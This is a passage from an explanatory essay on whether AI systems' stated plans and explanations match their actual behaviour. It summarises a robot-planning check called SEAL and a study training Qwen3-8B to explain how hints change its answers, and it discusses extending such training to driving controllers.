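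A robot's actions can also fail to match the plan it writes. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had Gemini divide recordings of a simulated robot into steps and write a short plan for each, then checked the annotations by hand. They trained the learner to write the full plan, what it had finished and what to do next before acting. On ten familiar tasks, its plans were always correct, and most failures happened because its movements didn't follow them. In one example, the robot planned to pick up a can of soup but picked up the cream cheese.

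Their solution, SEAL, checks the movements before the robot makes them:

1. The robot writes the next step of its plan.
2. It proposes up to ten sequences of movements for that step.
3. A simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence.
4. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the first image of the episode and decides whether the step has succeeded.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

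SEAL completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks, depending on the training data, and more than 91% when the instructions used different wording. With a new background and camera angle, it completed 45%, more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method. On tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, choosing from ten sequences instead of using only one raised success by 15 percentage points.

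All of these tests took place in simulation, where the program could try each movement in an exact copy of the robot's world. A real robot would need a model that predicts outcomes, and that model's mistakes would weaken the check. GPT-4o also makes errors, especially when an object is partly hidden. If none of the ten sequences works, SEAL cannot choose a good one.

SEAL makes a robot's text a better predictor of what the robot will do next, which is useful to someone standing beside it, but not a better explanation of why the robot does it. The check passes any movement that puts the soup in the gripper, even if the robot reached for the soup because it was the nearest object.

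### Training a model to predict itself

The most hopeful evidence comes from language models trained on explanations that researchers could check. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked how its answer would change without the hint. They determined the correct explanation by running the model on each question with and without the hint. If it answered A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation was that the answer would change to B.

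They then trained the model on a fixed set of these explanations, with an objective in two parts:

loss = −log π(explanation | question about the hint) + λ × (drift from the original answers)

The second part penalises the model for changing how it answers ordinary questions. Its answers still change somewhat, so by the end of training the fixed explanations describe an earlier version of the model. Suppose the trained model now answers B with or without the hint. An explanation that imitates the fixed ones would still be that the hint changes the answer, but the true explanation would be that the answer stays the same.

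On questions held out of training, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour about 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues report that when the two behaviours differed and the explanation matched one of them, it matched the current one 79% of the time. This figure was 82% in a test of whether the model judges people more kindly when they tell their own story, and 63% in a test of whether a user's stated role affects its refusals. Before training, the model explained itself correctly only 14% to 18% of the time, even with examples in the prompt.

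The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations:

- The new behaviour might just be easier to describe. But a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B that trained on the new explanations matched the first model's behaviour only 78.5% of the time, so the first model had an advantage in describing itself.
- The model might always give the same reply. But it was accurate both when its answer would change and when it wouldn't.
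- The explanations might come from a separate process inside the model. But when the researchers transplanted internal activity from one question to another, the changes that affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation (correlation 0.89). The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty on drift, and 0.20 before any training.

Without that penalty, the explanations matched the model's original behaviour better than its current behaviour. The model had learned to describe how it used to behave, as one would expect from imitation.

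Training Qwen on explanations of a different model's behaviour also worked. The team replaced Qwen's explanations with explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time, but kept Qwen's answers close to its original ones. Qwen's explanations still matched its current behaviour better than that of either original model, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. In another experiment, the team trained Qwen to answer nonsense questions without giving it explanations, and it could then explain its new answers correctly 90.5% of the time.

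It isn't clear what causes this effect. When Guo and colleagues deliberately added errors, the model learned to explain itself if at least 70% of the explanations matched its current behaviour, and failed at 60% or below. But that experiment used faster training than the one with Llama's explanations, so 70% isn't a general threshold. Faster training also made the model drift further from its original behaviour. That drift should have weakened the effect, but the effect grew stronger. Training that adjusts fewer parameters often didn't produce the effect.

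Each model was also trained and tested on a single kind of cue, with replies in a fixed format. The models explained their answers in response to a separate question, whereas agents trained on narrations write their reasons before they act.

### Would this work with narrations of people or controllers?

The experiment with Llama's explanations is encouraging because narrations also describe another actor. But the researchers knew those explanations were true of Llama because they had run it with and without the cue. A narration of an old driving recording is a guess about what the driver would have done without the pedestrian, and nobody can check it by rerunning the drive.

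A narrator's mistakes also follow a pattern. If the narrator tends to blame pedestrians, the learner can predict the narrations by checking the scene for a pedestrian, without using any information about its own braking. Guo and colleagues deliberately introduced errors at random in their experiment, so there was no such pattern to learn. Training on ordinary narrations therefore seems more likely to teach a learner what the narrator expects of drivers than how to report its own behaviour.

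Controllers and game solvers are better candidates because developers can rerun them. A program could run a driving controller with and without the pedestrian, record whether it brakes, and train a learner on the result. The learner would also have to behave like the controller in both versions of the scene. If matches in the two versions were independent, a learner that matched the controller 90% of the time in each would match it in both 81% of the time. But a learner that has only copied recorded drives might match 90% of the time in the original scenes and 60% in the edited ones, so it would match in both only 54% of the time.

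Developers could avoid this problem by running the learner itself in edited scenes and using its behaviour there as the correct answers to questions such as "Would you have braked without the pedestrian?" They could train it on those answers separately, while keeping the narrations that improve its performance. It would then learn about its own policy, regardless of what the original driver was thinking. The studies of driving models already use the image-editing tools this would require, but Guo and colleagues tested only text cues. Even if the method improved the learner's answers to those questions, developers would still need to test the reasons it writes before acting.
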